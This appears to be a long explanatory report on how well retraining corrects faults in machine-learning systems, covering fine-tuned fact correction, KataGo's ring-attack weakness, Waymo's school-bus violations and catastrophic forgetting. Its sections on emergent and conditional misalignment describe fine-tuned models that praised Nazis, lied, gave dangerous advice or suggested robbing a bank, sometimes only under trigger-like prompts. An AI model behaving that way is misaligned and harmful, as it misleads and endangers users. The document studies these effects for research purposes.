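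The model could reverse the facts about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities almost perfectly when the prompt contained them, but it was almost always wrong after being fine-tuned on them. Whatever the question, the fine-tuned model chose names that had been answers in training. Putting the information in the prompt also gave better results than fine-tuning did on syllogisms ("All glon are yomp. All troff are glon.") and on a larger set of facts about invented categories of animals and objects.

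Fine-tuning did better when the facts were connected to one another. In the larger set, the model could reverse some facts after fine-tuning alone, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings can use that fact to infer that "eagles are a type of bird", without having to reverse "birds include eagles".

The researchers then used in-context learning, the stronger method, to improve fine-tuning. They put the training facts in the model's prompt, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then matched or outperformed the model with the facts in its prompt on many of the tests. As with the self-distillation described earlier, fine-tuning taught the model to do something it could previously do only with the right text in its prompt.

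This is the most practical approach covered here to memorised corrections. Developers who want a model to answer Berlin instead of Frankfurt can have it list what else must change and train it on that list too. The method still depends on the model finding the relevant consequences. Questions about categories for which the training data contained only one fact remained difficult for every method, and the study tested only one model family.

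### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior well beyond the examples trained on. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

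In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers did, although a reward contains much less information than a written answer.

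A batch of corrections can contain mistakes, even though no developer would deliberately use insecure code as a correction. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. Bad labels can therefore cause problems beyond the particular errors they contain.

To find out why, the researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features people can often interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

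Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Strengthening a villainous character makes the bad code in all 6,000 training examples more likely, so training strengthens that character as well as, or instead of, teaching the model a narrow habit of writing bad code. The character then affects the model's answers on every subject.

Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, but none gave a strong result in which the model learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

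A small amount of further training reversed most of the misalignment that a GPT-4o model had developed after training on insecure code. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 120 examples of secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. The correction extended as far beyond its training examples as the misalignment had, as the third premise requires. On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

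### Whether fine-tuning removes a fault or covers it

Two models can give the same right answers after a correction even though one has lost the fault and the other has only learned to suppress it. Fine-tuning tends towards suppression. With the usual loss for language models, each example raises the score of the right next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. At p = 99%, this effect is about a hundredth of what it is near zero. Training therefore nearly stops once the model gives the right answers to its examples with high probability, whether or not the source of the old answers is still there. The loss also doesn't directly depend on the model's answers to inputs unlike those examples, so training may leave those answers unchanged.

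Dubiński and colleagues looked for such remnants by making the test questions resemble the original bad data. They first trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when the instructions asked for each answer as Python code, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22%.

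A second experiment trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 9% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The harmless recipes had taught the model when to behave well without removing the bad behaviour.

Training on good examples after the bad ones was much more effective. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, and with the Python instructions 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave none. The 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three trained models), all to two of the questions. Some of the fault remained, but the result shows that later training can greatly reduce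 a fault even under the conditions most likely to bring it back.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of examples affects how much of a fault remains. Their model was more likely to write insecure code after retraining on good health advice than after retraining on secure code, although both kinds of retraining stopped most of the misaligned answers. The researchers concluded that examples from the original subject may reverse the earlier training, while examples from another subject mainly suppress its wider effects.

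A clean score on a standard test can't show whether retraining removed a fault or only covered it. The test may be too small. If the true fault rate is 0.41%, a test of 100 answers has a 66% chance of finding no fault, and it takes about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The test must also include inputs that might trigger the fault, and developers who don't know where the fault came from may not think of them. An opponent can search for such inputs deliberately, as happened with the Go programs described in the next section.

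Looking inside the model can help detect problems before they show up in its answers. In Wang and colleagues' data mixtures, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the score for misaligned answers was still zero. This works best when developers already know which feature to watch.

Developers can also test a correction by deliberately retraining the model to produce the fault and measuring how quickly it returns. In an invented example, a model that never had the fault needs 400 bad examples before one in ten of its answers is faulty. If a corrected model needs 380, the correction removed nearly everything that made the fault easy to learn, whereas if it needs only 40, most of the fault was still there. Developers need the comparison with an unaffected model because ordinary models already contain much of what a fault requires. Vetter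 and colleagues made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening single features.

Developers can also continue training the model on unrelated material and check whether the old behaviour returns. Cheng and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can undo edits, which would be expected if the edits had hidden the old facts without erasing them. The finding doesn't prove this, because a model that loses an edit could give a new wrong answer instead of the original one.

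Removing knowledge completely is not always desirable. A model that knew nothing about insecure code could not warn a programmer about it, so a good correction may have to leave the knowledge in place and change only how the model uses it. As long as the weights stay fixed, such a correction fails only if some input triggers the old behaviour. If developers keep retraining the model, they also have to check that training on other subjects has not brought the old behaviour back.

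## Two long attempts to train away a known fault

Go programs and robotaxis provide a longer test of the third premise. In both cases, the developers knew about the fault, had examples of it, and updated the system more than once to correct it.

### How a ring of stones defeats a Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest programs play far better than any human and learn mostly by playing against themselves. They also search ahead before each move, in steps called visits. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

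For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and eventually won 97% of its games. It lets KataGo surround one of its small groups, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. A ring can be captured like any other group, but KataGo treats it as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Searching further ahead did not reliably protect KataGo, since the attacker could still win when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

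Go is a good test of whether corrections generalise, because several other explanations for a lasting error don't apply. The rules never change, so there is no drift. The training signal is accurate because the final position shows exactly who won. The fault is also easy to describe, and a person who understands it can quickly teach a novice to defend against it.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer began training against the ring attack in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of the program's practice games started from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found variations of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that the retrained program no longer lost to the original attacker but did lose to new attackers trained against the updated versions.

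| KataGo version | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original ring attack | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger, oblong ring | 56% | 65,536 |

More search usually makes KataGo harder to beat, so the 56% in the last row is a more serious failure than it looks. The gift attack exploits a different fault, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. In February 2024 the developer added examples of this attack and the latest ring attack to the training, but the version from May still lost to the oblong ring.

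Tseng and colleagues then tried a more systematic defence:

1. Train KataGo until its results against the latest attacker stop improving. About 18% of its games are against that attacker and the rest are against itself.
2. Train the attacker against the improved KataGo.
3. Repeat, for nine rounds in total.

With a moderate amount of search, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had faced in training. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games against them, a form of replay. But the ninth attacker won 42% of its games against the final version, even at 65,536 visits.

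That attacker had been trained against KataGo in every round, so the researchers also trained one that had never played the intermediate versions. The new attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits, though its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched further ahead.

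Every attacker in the nine rounds used a ring, and so did the new one. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common.

The third defence changed the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained ring attacker beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which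 had never trained against a program of this type.

The convolutional design is therefore not the main cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never have an incentive to try a ring attack, and so never learns to evaluate one.

Training taught the program to beat the known attacks, and over the nine rounds this took one-eighteenth of the computation used to find new ones. Tseng and colleagues think a large and varied enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust. Their experiments don't rule this out, but nine rounds of accurate correction did not remove a fault that a novice can learn to avoid.

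More recent results from other fields are mixed. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a network that detects errors in quantum computers. Training the network against a known attack cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 16%, but a retrained attacker found a new weak point. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), programs that had learned poker by self-play did not recover with further training when an opponent took away their most important options. By contrast, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that repeated training against an improving attacker made language models steadily more resistant to attacks in separate tests. Such tests are easier to pass than a new attacker trained against the finished model, the kind of attacker that beat KataGo.

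### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In autumn 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly failed to stay stopped. In a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo attributed this to a software release dated 20 August (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

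On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo changed the software so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way, and installed the change in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it wrote to the Austin school district that updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district replied on 20 November that it had recorded 19 violations, five of them since that letter, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations,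 emailed the company to ask whether it had a suitable fix and planned a recall.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and its listed remedy was the November update, which every car already had.

In mid-December the district brought school buses and stop-arm signals from across its fleet to a car park for half a day so that Waymo could collect data on them, according to Briefly's summary of the WIRED report *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses. It Didn't Work*. The violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Pickford, a district official,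 told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning".

The district's own figures suggest some improvement. It recorded an average of 1.5 violations a week in November, but only five more in the eight weeks after its letter. School holidays account for part of the difference.

At least one of the January violations had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally.

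### How matters stood in late 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the November 2025 update was an adequate remedy, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

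That doesn't show that the update had no effect, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose NHTSA had counted 18 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November 2025, and 27 in the 50 weeks after that. Then 60% would have come after the update, even though the rate had fallen from two a week to about one every two weeks. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency's filing marks the total as confidential.

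Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is right, something probably did improve. At the earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, 20 school weeks in Austin alone would have produced about 30 violations, and it would be surprising if none had led to a citation. But citations leave out violations that nobody records or tickets, and Waymo didn't say in its reply which change helped.

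It is also unclear how much of this work was retraining. The public record describes software updates, but giving one goal priority over another could mean rewriting a rule, adjusting a setting or retraining a network, and the recall report does not specify which. The session with the buses looks more like training data collection, but the public record does not show whether Waymo trained on the recordings. The case is therefore evidence about repeatedly correcting a system that contains learned components, and only indirectly about retraining.

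### A good average and a known fault

Waymo's overall safety record looks much better. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June.

This figure is compatible with a persistent school-bus fault. The recall report lists 12 citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and no collisions, so none of the 12 would appear in a count of injury crashes. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, which means roughly one such citation every 1.2 million miles. Even if passing a school bus were very dangerous, these encounters are too small a share of the driving to affect the average much.

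Waymo cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries when an Austin television station asked about the violations. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a good record does not excuse exposing children to a danger the company could avoid. The injury rate is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it can't show whether the company had fixed this fault, or whether it should have kept its cars away from school buses until it had.

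### What opponents and rare cases reveal

An opponent who adapts is a much harsher test of generalisation than ordinary use. Suppose a fault has 1,000 equally common variants and retraining fixes 990 of them. If the variants turn up at random, failures fall by 99%. But an opponent who finds one of the remaining ten can use it every time, so the correction does almost nothing against that opponent except make a working variant harder to find. KataGo's record comes from games against adaptive opponents, so its defences could have covered a large part of the error class and still lost most games to a new attacker.

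Win rates against such attackers therefore show whether a correction covers the whole class, rather than how far it generalises on average. Full coverage matters wherever somebody has a reason to look for gaps, as spammers do.

Even a partial correction would have reduced the danger roughly in proportion to the share of cases it fixed, because nobody was trying to trick Waymo's cars into passing school buses. But that share is hard to measure when the fault is rare. If an update had cut the rate of citations by 90%, to one every 12 million miles, Waymo would have needed about 36 million miles without a citation to be 95% confident that the rate was at least that low. At two million miles a week, that would take 18 weeks of driving, excluding summer holidays.

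Rare failures are also hard to sort into classes, because the classes depend on cause and a school district counts violations by outcome. The district counts the same violation whether the car's software classifies it as blocking the bus or a remote assistant gives the car a wrong answer. Waymo could have fixed the first fault completely and still seen the count rise. The violations after November therefore don't prove that the correction failed to generalise, whereas the Go researchers could confirm that the same fault had recurred by finding another ring in each lost game.

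Developers can search for rare failures in simulation, much as the Go attackers searched for winning positions, instead of waiting for them on the road. This search finds only failures the simulation can produce. A simulation that models only the car and assumes the remote assistant always answers correctly would have missed what happened on 12 January.

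## How correcting one error can cause others

Waymo says the school-bus fault began with a software update to its cars. The fourth premise rules out this kind of damage by assuming that a model still gets right everything it got right before. That premise can be false because continued training can make a model forget what it learned, and a new model trained from scratch may fail on cases that the old one got right.

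### Why one correction disturbs another

A training step changes each weight by −η times the gradient of the loss on the new example, where η is the step size. To estimate the effect on an old example, multiply each weight's change by the rate at which the old loss responds to that weight, and add up the results:

change in old loss ≈ −η × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, as in the perceptron's score. The dot product is positive if the same weight changes reduce both losses, so the step helps the old example too. It is negative if the changes that help the new example raise the old example's loss. In the spam filter, messages with no words in common do not affect each other.

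The spam message in the first section had four vocabulary words and scored −1, and one step with η = 0.5 raised the weight of each word by 0.37. Suppose a legitimate message has six vocabulary words, shares two of them with the spam, and also scores −1, which keeps it in the inbox with a loss of 0.31. The new gradient is −0.73 for each of the spam's words, and the old gradient is 0.27 for each of the legitimate message's words. Only the two shared words contribute to the dot product, which is 2 × (−0.73) × 0.27 = −0.39, so the formula predicts that the old loss will rise by 0.20. It actually rises by 0.25, because the loss gets steeper as the legitimate message's score rises. That score is now −0.27, and a second step on the same spam message raises it to 0.12, which sends the legitimate message to the spam folder.

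When the loss covers only the new examples, it does not penalise errors that the correction causes elsewhere. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that can mix an old behaviour with a new one. Supervised training of this model on new examples alone reduces the share of the old behaviour to zero.

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems involving the number 1 and then on problems involving 2. The network quickly lost the ability to solve the first set, an effect they called catastrophic interference. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in a language model with 2 million weights. As the model learned in turn to add, reverse digits, sort digits and do a second kind of addition, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed.

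### Forgetting in ordinary training

Developers of released models rarely train on one narrow task after another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) used 12 public benchmarks to test nearly 30 models before and after a stage of further training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before this stage and incorrectly after it, then subtracted the number of such changes they would expect from guessing.

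Suppose accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70%, and no answer improves. If every wrong answer was an unlucky guess, the 20% that were wrong at first imply that another 6.7% were right by luck. Since 30% of answers are wrong afterwards, chance would account for about 6.7% × 30% = 2% of questions changing from right to wrong, leaving 8% as real forgetting. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.)

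Fine-tuning models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training models to reason step by step caused similar losses but larger gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less. Harmon and colleagues conclude that widely used training methods cause far less forgetting than earlier experiments suggested.

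They compared their results with published ones instead of running both kinds of training side by side. Their categories also allow for substantial losses. "Low" forgetting means that a model's answers changed from right to wrong on less than 10% of all questions, and "moderate" means 10% to 20%.

Training on a broader mix of data seems to reduce forgetting. Among models that received a lot of extra reasoning training, the OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mixture, had low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained mainly on programming, had consistently high forgetting. Some of that loss came from models answering with a number when the test required the letter of an option, so a wrong answer after training doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge.

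### Learning facts one at a time

The laboratory experiments more closely resemble the work of a developer who corrects factual errors as users report them. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught the model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. They trained a small set of extra weights for each fact and merged it into the model before starting the next.

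Researchers trained a model on twenty facts, one after another, using two versions of the training. One version repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats. The other used 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked new questions about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% correctly after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples.

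Researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, varying the wording of the first fact and of the later ones separately to see which affected how well it retained the first fact. The table shows how many questions about that fact the model still answered correctly.

| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
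| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The model retained much more of the first fact when its training on later facts was varied. Varying the training on the first fact itself did not protect it. A developer therefore can't make a correction permanent just by teaching it well, because whether it lasts depends on how later corrections are made.

In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact after later training. Yet the fact's statement still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained from the earlier training. The later training seems to have made these facts harder to use without fully erasing them.

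In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four model-editing methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, making up to 500 edits in sequence. The AlphaEdit method best retained edits to isolated facts, such as a person's age. With this method, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 73% of questions about earlier edits, and a DeepSeek model answered 98%. But when the researchers reworded the questions, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by 93 percentage points. Its edits were largely tied to particular wording, much as the edits described earlier did not carry over to related facts.

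The other three methods retained less than 7% of isolated facts on every model, partly because they often failed to make the edit in the first place. They generally did better on multiple-choice questions about relationships in a simulated social network, although a model can get some of those right by guessing. *ForgetBench* tests only editing, so it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning than O'Neill and colleagues' experiments.

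### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The training method also affects forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by reinforcement learning and some by supervised fine-tuning on given answers. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most of all after training on mathematics.

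Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. They tested this with a small network that had to answer with any even digit when shown a handwritten even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network initially answers "4" 40% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and odd digits the rest. It could reach perfect accuracy by answering "4" 80% of the time and "2" 20%, or "4" 20% of the time and "2" 80%. The first solution changes the network less because it keeps the two answers in their original proportion. Reinforcement learning tends towards this solution because it strengthens answers the network already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves the network towards whatever labels the examples contain.

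The researchers measured this change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. A curve predicting forgetting from the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in the small network and 71% in the language models. When they fine-tuned the small network on labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its labels keep the divergence low.

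Later studies support parts of this account. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) traces the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on answers from the current model. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the researchers regenerated its examples from the current model on every pass through the data, but not when all the examples came from the original model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model learned from the same Qwen teacher, and the Gemma model forgot much more widely. On one difficult science test, the Qwen model even outperformed the models trained by reinforcement learning.

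Differences in KL divergence do not explain every result. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a model that retained more of its earlier learning after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even though reinforcement learning produced the larger KL divergence.

The overview *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, by cameronrwolfe, describes an experiment in which a model learned seven visual tasks in sequence without reusing data from earlier tasks. With supervised fine-tuning, the model averaged 54% accuracy and lost the most on the earliest tasks, while with reinforcement learning it did about as well as when trained on all seven together. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found negligible loss of instruction-following after further reinforcement learning. But Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns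 of forgetting from both methods in released models. Those models differ in many ways besides the training method, so the advantage of reinforcement learning is clearest in controlled comparisons.

### Forgetting on a fixed set of problems

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even when the training problems never change. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained models on fixed sets of logic puzzles, mathematics problems and programming tasks. As described earlier, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. As the model changes, so do the problems that affect its weights and the answers it learns from. An ability can decline while training concentrates on other problems. If the model stops producing right answers to a problem, it can no longer learn from its own successes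 on it.

To test whether this changing sequence causes forgetting, the researchers collected the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on them, one in the original order and another in random order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. Similar forgetting occurred when the researchers kept mastered problems in the sequence, so the loss of those problems wasn't the only cause.

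Shen and colleagues split the change in pass@1 into the average rise from each problem's starting success rate to its best, and the average fall from that best to its final rate. They also tried replay, adding earlier correct answers to each training step and favouring problems the model rarely solved. The table gives the results in percentage points for Qwen3-8B on mathematics.

| Method | Rise to best | Fall from best | Net gain | Final pass@1 | Final pass@64 |
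|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 17.5 | 10.7 | 34.4 | 68.8 |
| With replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 17.6 | 41.3 | 75.5 |

Without replay, the model lost well over half of what it had gained, even as its average score improved. Replay reduced the fall from the best score in seven of eight combinations and raised pass@64 in all eight. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw after reinforcement learning may therefore be avoidable forgetting. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, accuracy without replay stopped rising at 32% because the model no longer produced correct answers to learn from. With replay, it reached 59%. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so these experiments don't show how much forgetting occurs in larger models.

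### When repeated cycles reduce forgetting

Retraining a model on an old task can reduce how much it forgets that task later. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Task A requires a = 1 and task B requires a + b = 2, so a = b = 1 satisfies both. The weights start at zero, and training alternates between the tasks, starting with A and each time making the smallest change that solves the current task. The first round of training on B moves a from 1 to 1.5. After retraining on A returns a to 1, the second round on B moves it only to 1.25.

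| Cycle | Weights after task A | Weights after task B | Error on task A after task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5 | 1.25, 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0.75 | 1.125, 0.875 | 0.125 |

Training on task B always causes some forgetting of task A, but the amount halves with each cycle. Repetition helps because one set of weights can solve both tasks, as the first premise requires. If task B instead required a = 0, the error on task A would return to 1 every time. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) derives a general formula for repeated cycles of tasks that share a solution. One of its examples is a pedestrian detector that trains on morning, noon, evening and night in turn.

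*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (Davidson and Mozer, 2019) found a similar pattern in an ordinary neural network. The network learned to answer ten yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether they contained a red object, adding one question at a time. Half the training examples were about the newest question, and the rest were split equally among the older ones. Training continued until the network scored 95% on all the questions.

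At each stage, the researchers also trained a copy of the network on the newest question alone, to see how fast it forgot the others. The more often the network had trained on a question, the more slowly the copy forgot it. The second question interfered severely with the first, so an experiment with only two tasks would have missed the later improvement. But the network kept training on all the old questions between these tests, so the result shows that repeated practice makes knowledge more durable, not that a network trained only on new tasks would stop forgetting.

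Large language models can even recover forgotten material before they see it again. In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned models on a set of documents in the same order. After forgetting a document, the models improved on it again shortly before it reappeared. This recovery depends on a regular order, which a stream of user reports wouldn't have.

### Replay, penalties and restricted updates

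Replay adds the gradients of old examples to those of new ones. If the spam filter takes one step on the spam message and the legitimate message together, the weights of the two shared words rise by 0.23 instead of 0.37, and those of the legitimate message's other four words fall by 0.13. The spam message now scores 0.19, so the filter still catches it. The legitimate message scores −1.08, slightly further from being flagged than before.

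Replay is harder for a large language model, because its training data is enormous and often unavailable to people who want to adapt it. Marek and colleagues instead generated text with a frozen copy of the model, then penalised the model during training when its probabilities on that text differed from the copy's. In the arithmetic experiment, replaying self-generated examples removed the forgetting entirely.

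They also taught Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, to a Llama model with a billion weights, using about 200,000 examples. To get text resembling the model's pretraining data, they gave it only the marker that begins a document and let it continue. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge, but adding the penalty almost entirely prevented this drop. Training the model in the usual way to predict text from another model's pretraining data made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn that text as well.

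Replay uses a model's own text only to keep its existing behaviour stable. Research on model collapse shows that such text adds no new information, but replay doesn't depend on it for that. The text can also preserve existing mistakes, so the new examples have to be strong enough to correct them.

Replay cannot make room for new knowledge in a network that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on about 17,000 tokens per weight. Afterward, it couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, even with the penalty. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight had enough spare capacity to improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Some released models were trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so the limit could matter in practice. However, apart from the billion-weight Llama, the models in these experiments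 had between 2 million and 205 million weights. It remains unclear how close the largest models are to their capacity.

Another remedy penalises changes to the weights. Elastic weight consolidation gives each weight an importance, based on how much it contributes to performance on earlier tasks, and adds a penalty to the new loss:

total loss = new loss + λ × sum of [importance × (weight − old weight)²]

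The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correction needs two weights to rise by a total of 1, and their importances are 9 and 1. The penalty is smallest when the more important weight rises by 0.1 and the other by 0.9. The new training needs no old examples with this method, but a strong penalty prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Developers can also restrict the update, for example by using LoRA to train only a small set of extra weights. Or they can choose updates that overlap as little as possible with earlier ones, so that the dot product in the interference formula stays close to zero.

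Attempts to limit forgetting have had mixed results. O'Neill and colleagues reduced the overlap between successive LoRA updates by more than half, but this did not clearly improve accuracy on harder questions about the old facts, which was 46.7% with the restriction and 44.4% without it. In an experiment by Marek and colleagues on a model with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less of the new material than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more of the old. Smaller training steps reduced forgetting, but halving the step size roughly doubled the number of steps. With replay, the researchers could use large steps without much forgetting.

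### Regressions between versions

Replacing an old model with one trained from scratch can cause regressions, even though the new model has no earlier training to forget. Suppose the old model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. The new one fixes 60 of them but breaks 40 that were right, leaving 100 − 60 + 40 = 80 errors. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 8%, but half the remaining errors are new, and the product is worse for a user who relied on one of the 40 broken cases.

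If every later update also fixed 60% of the errors and broke 4.4% of the right answers (40 of 900), the number of errors would fall to 73, then 70, and settle at about 69. At that point, each update would create as many errors as it fixed, about 41.

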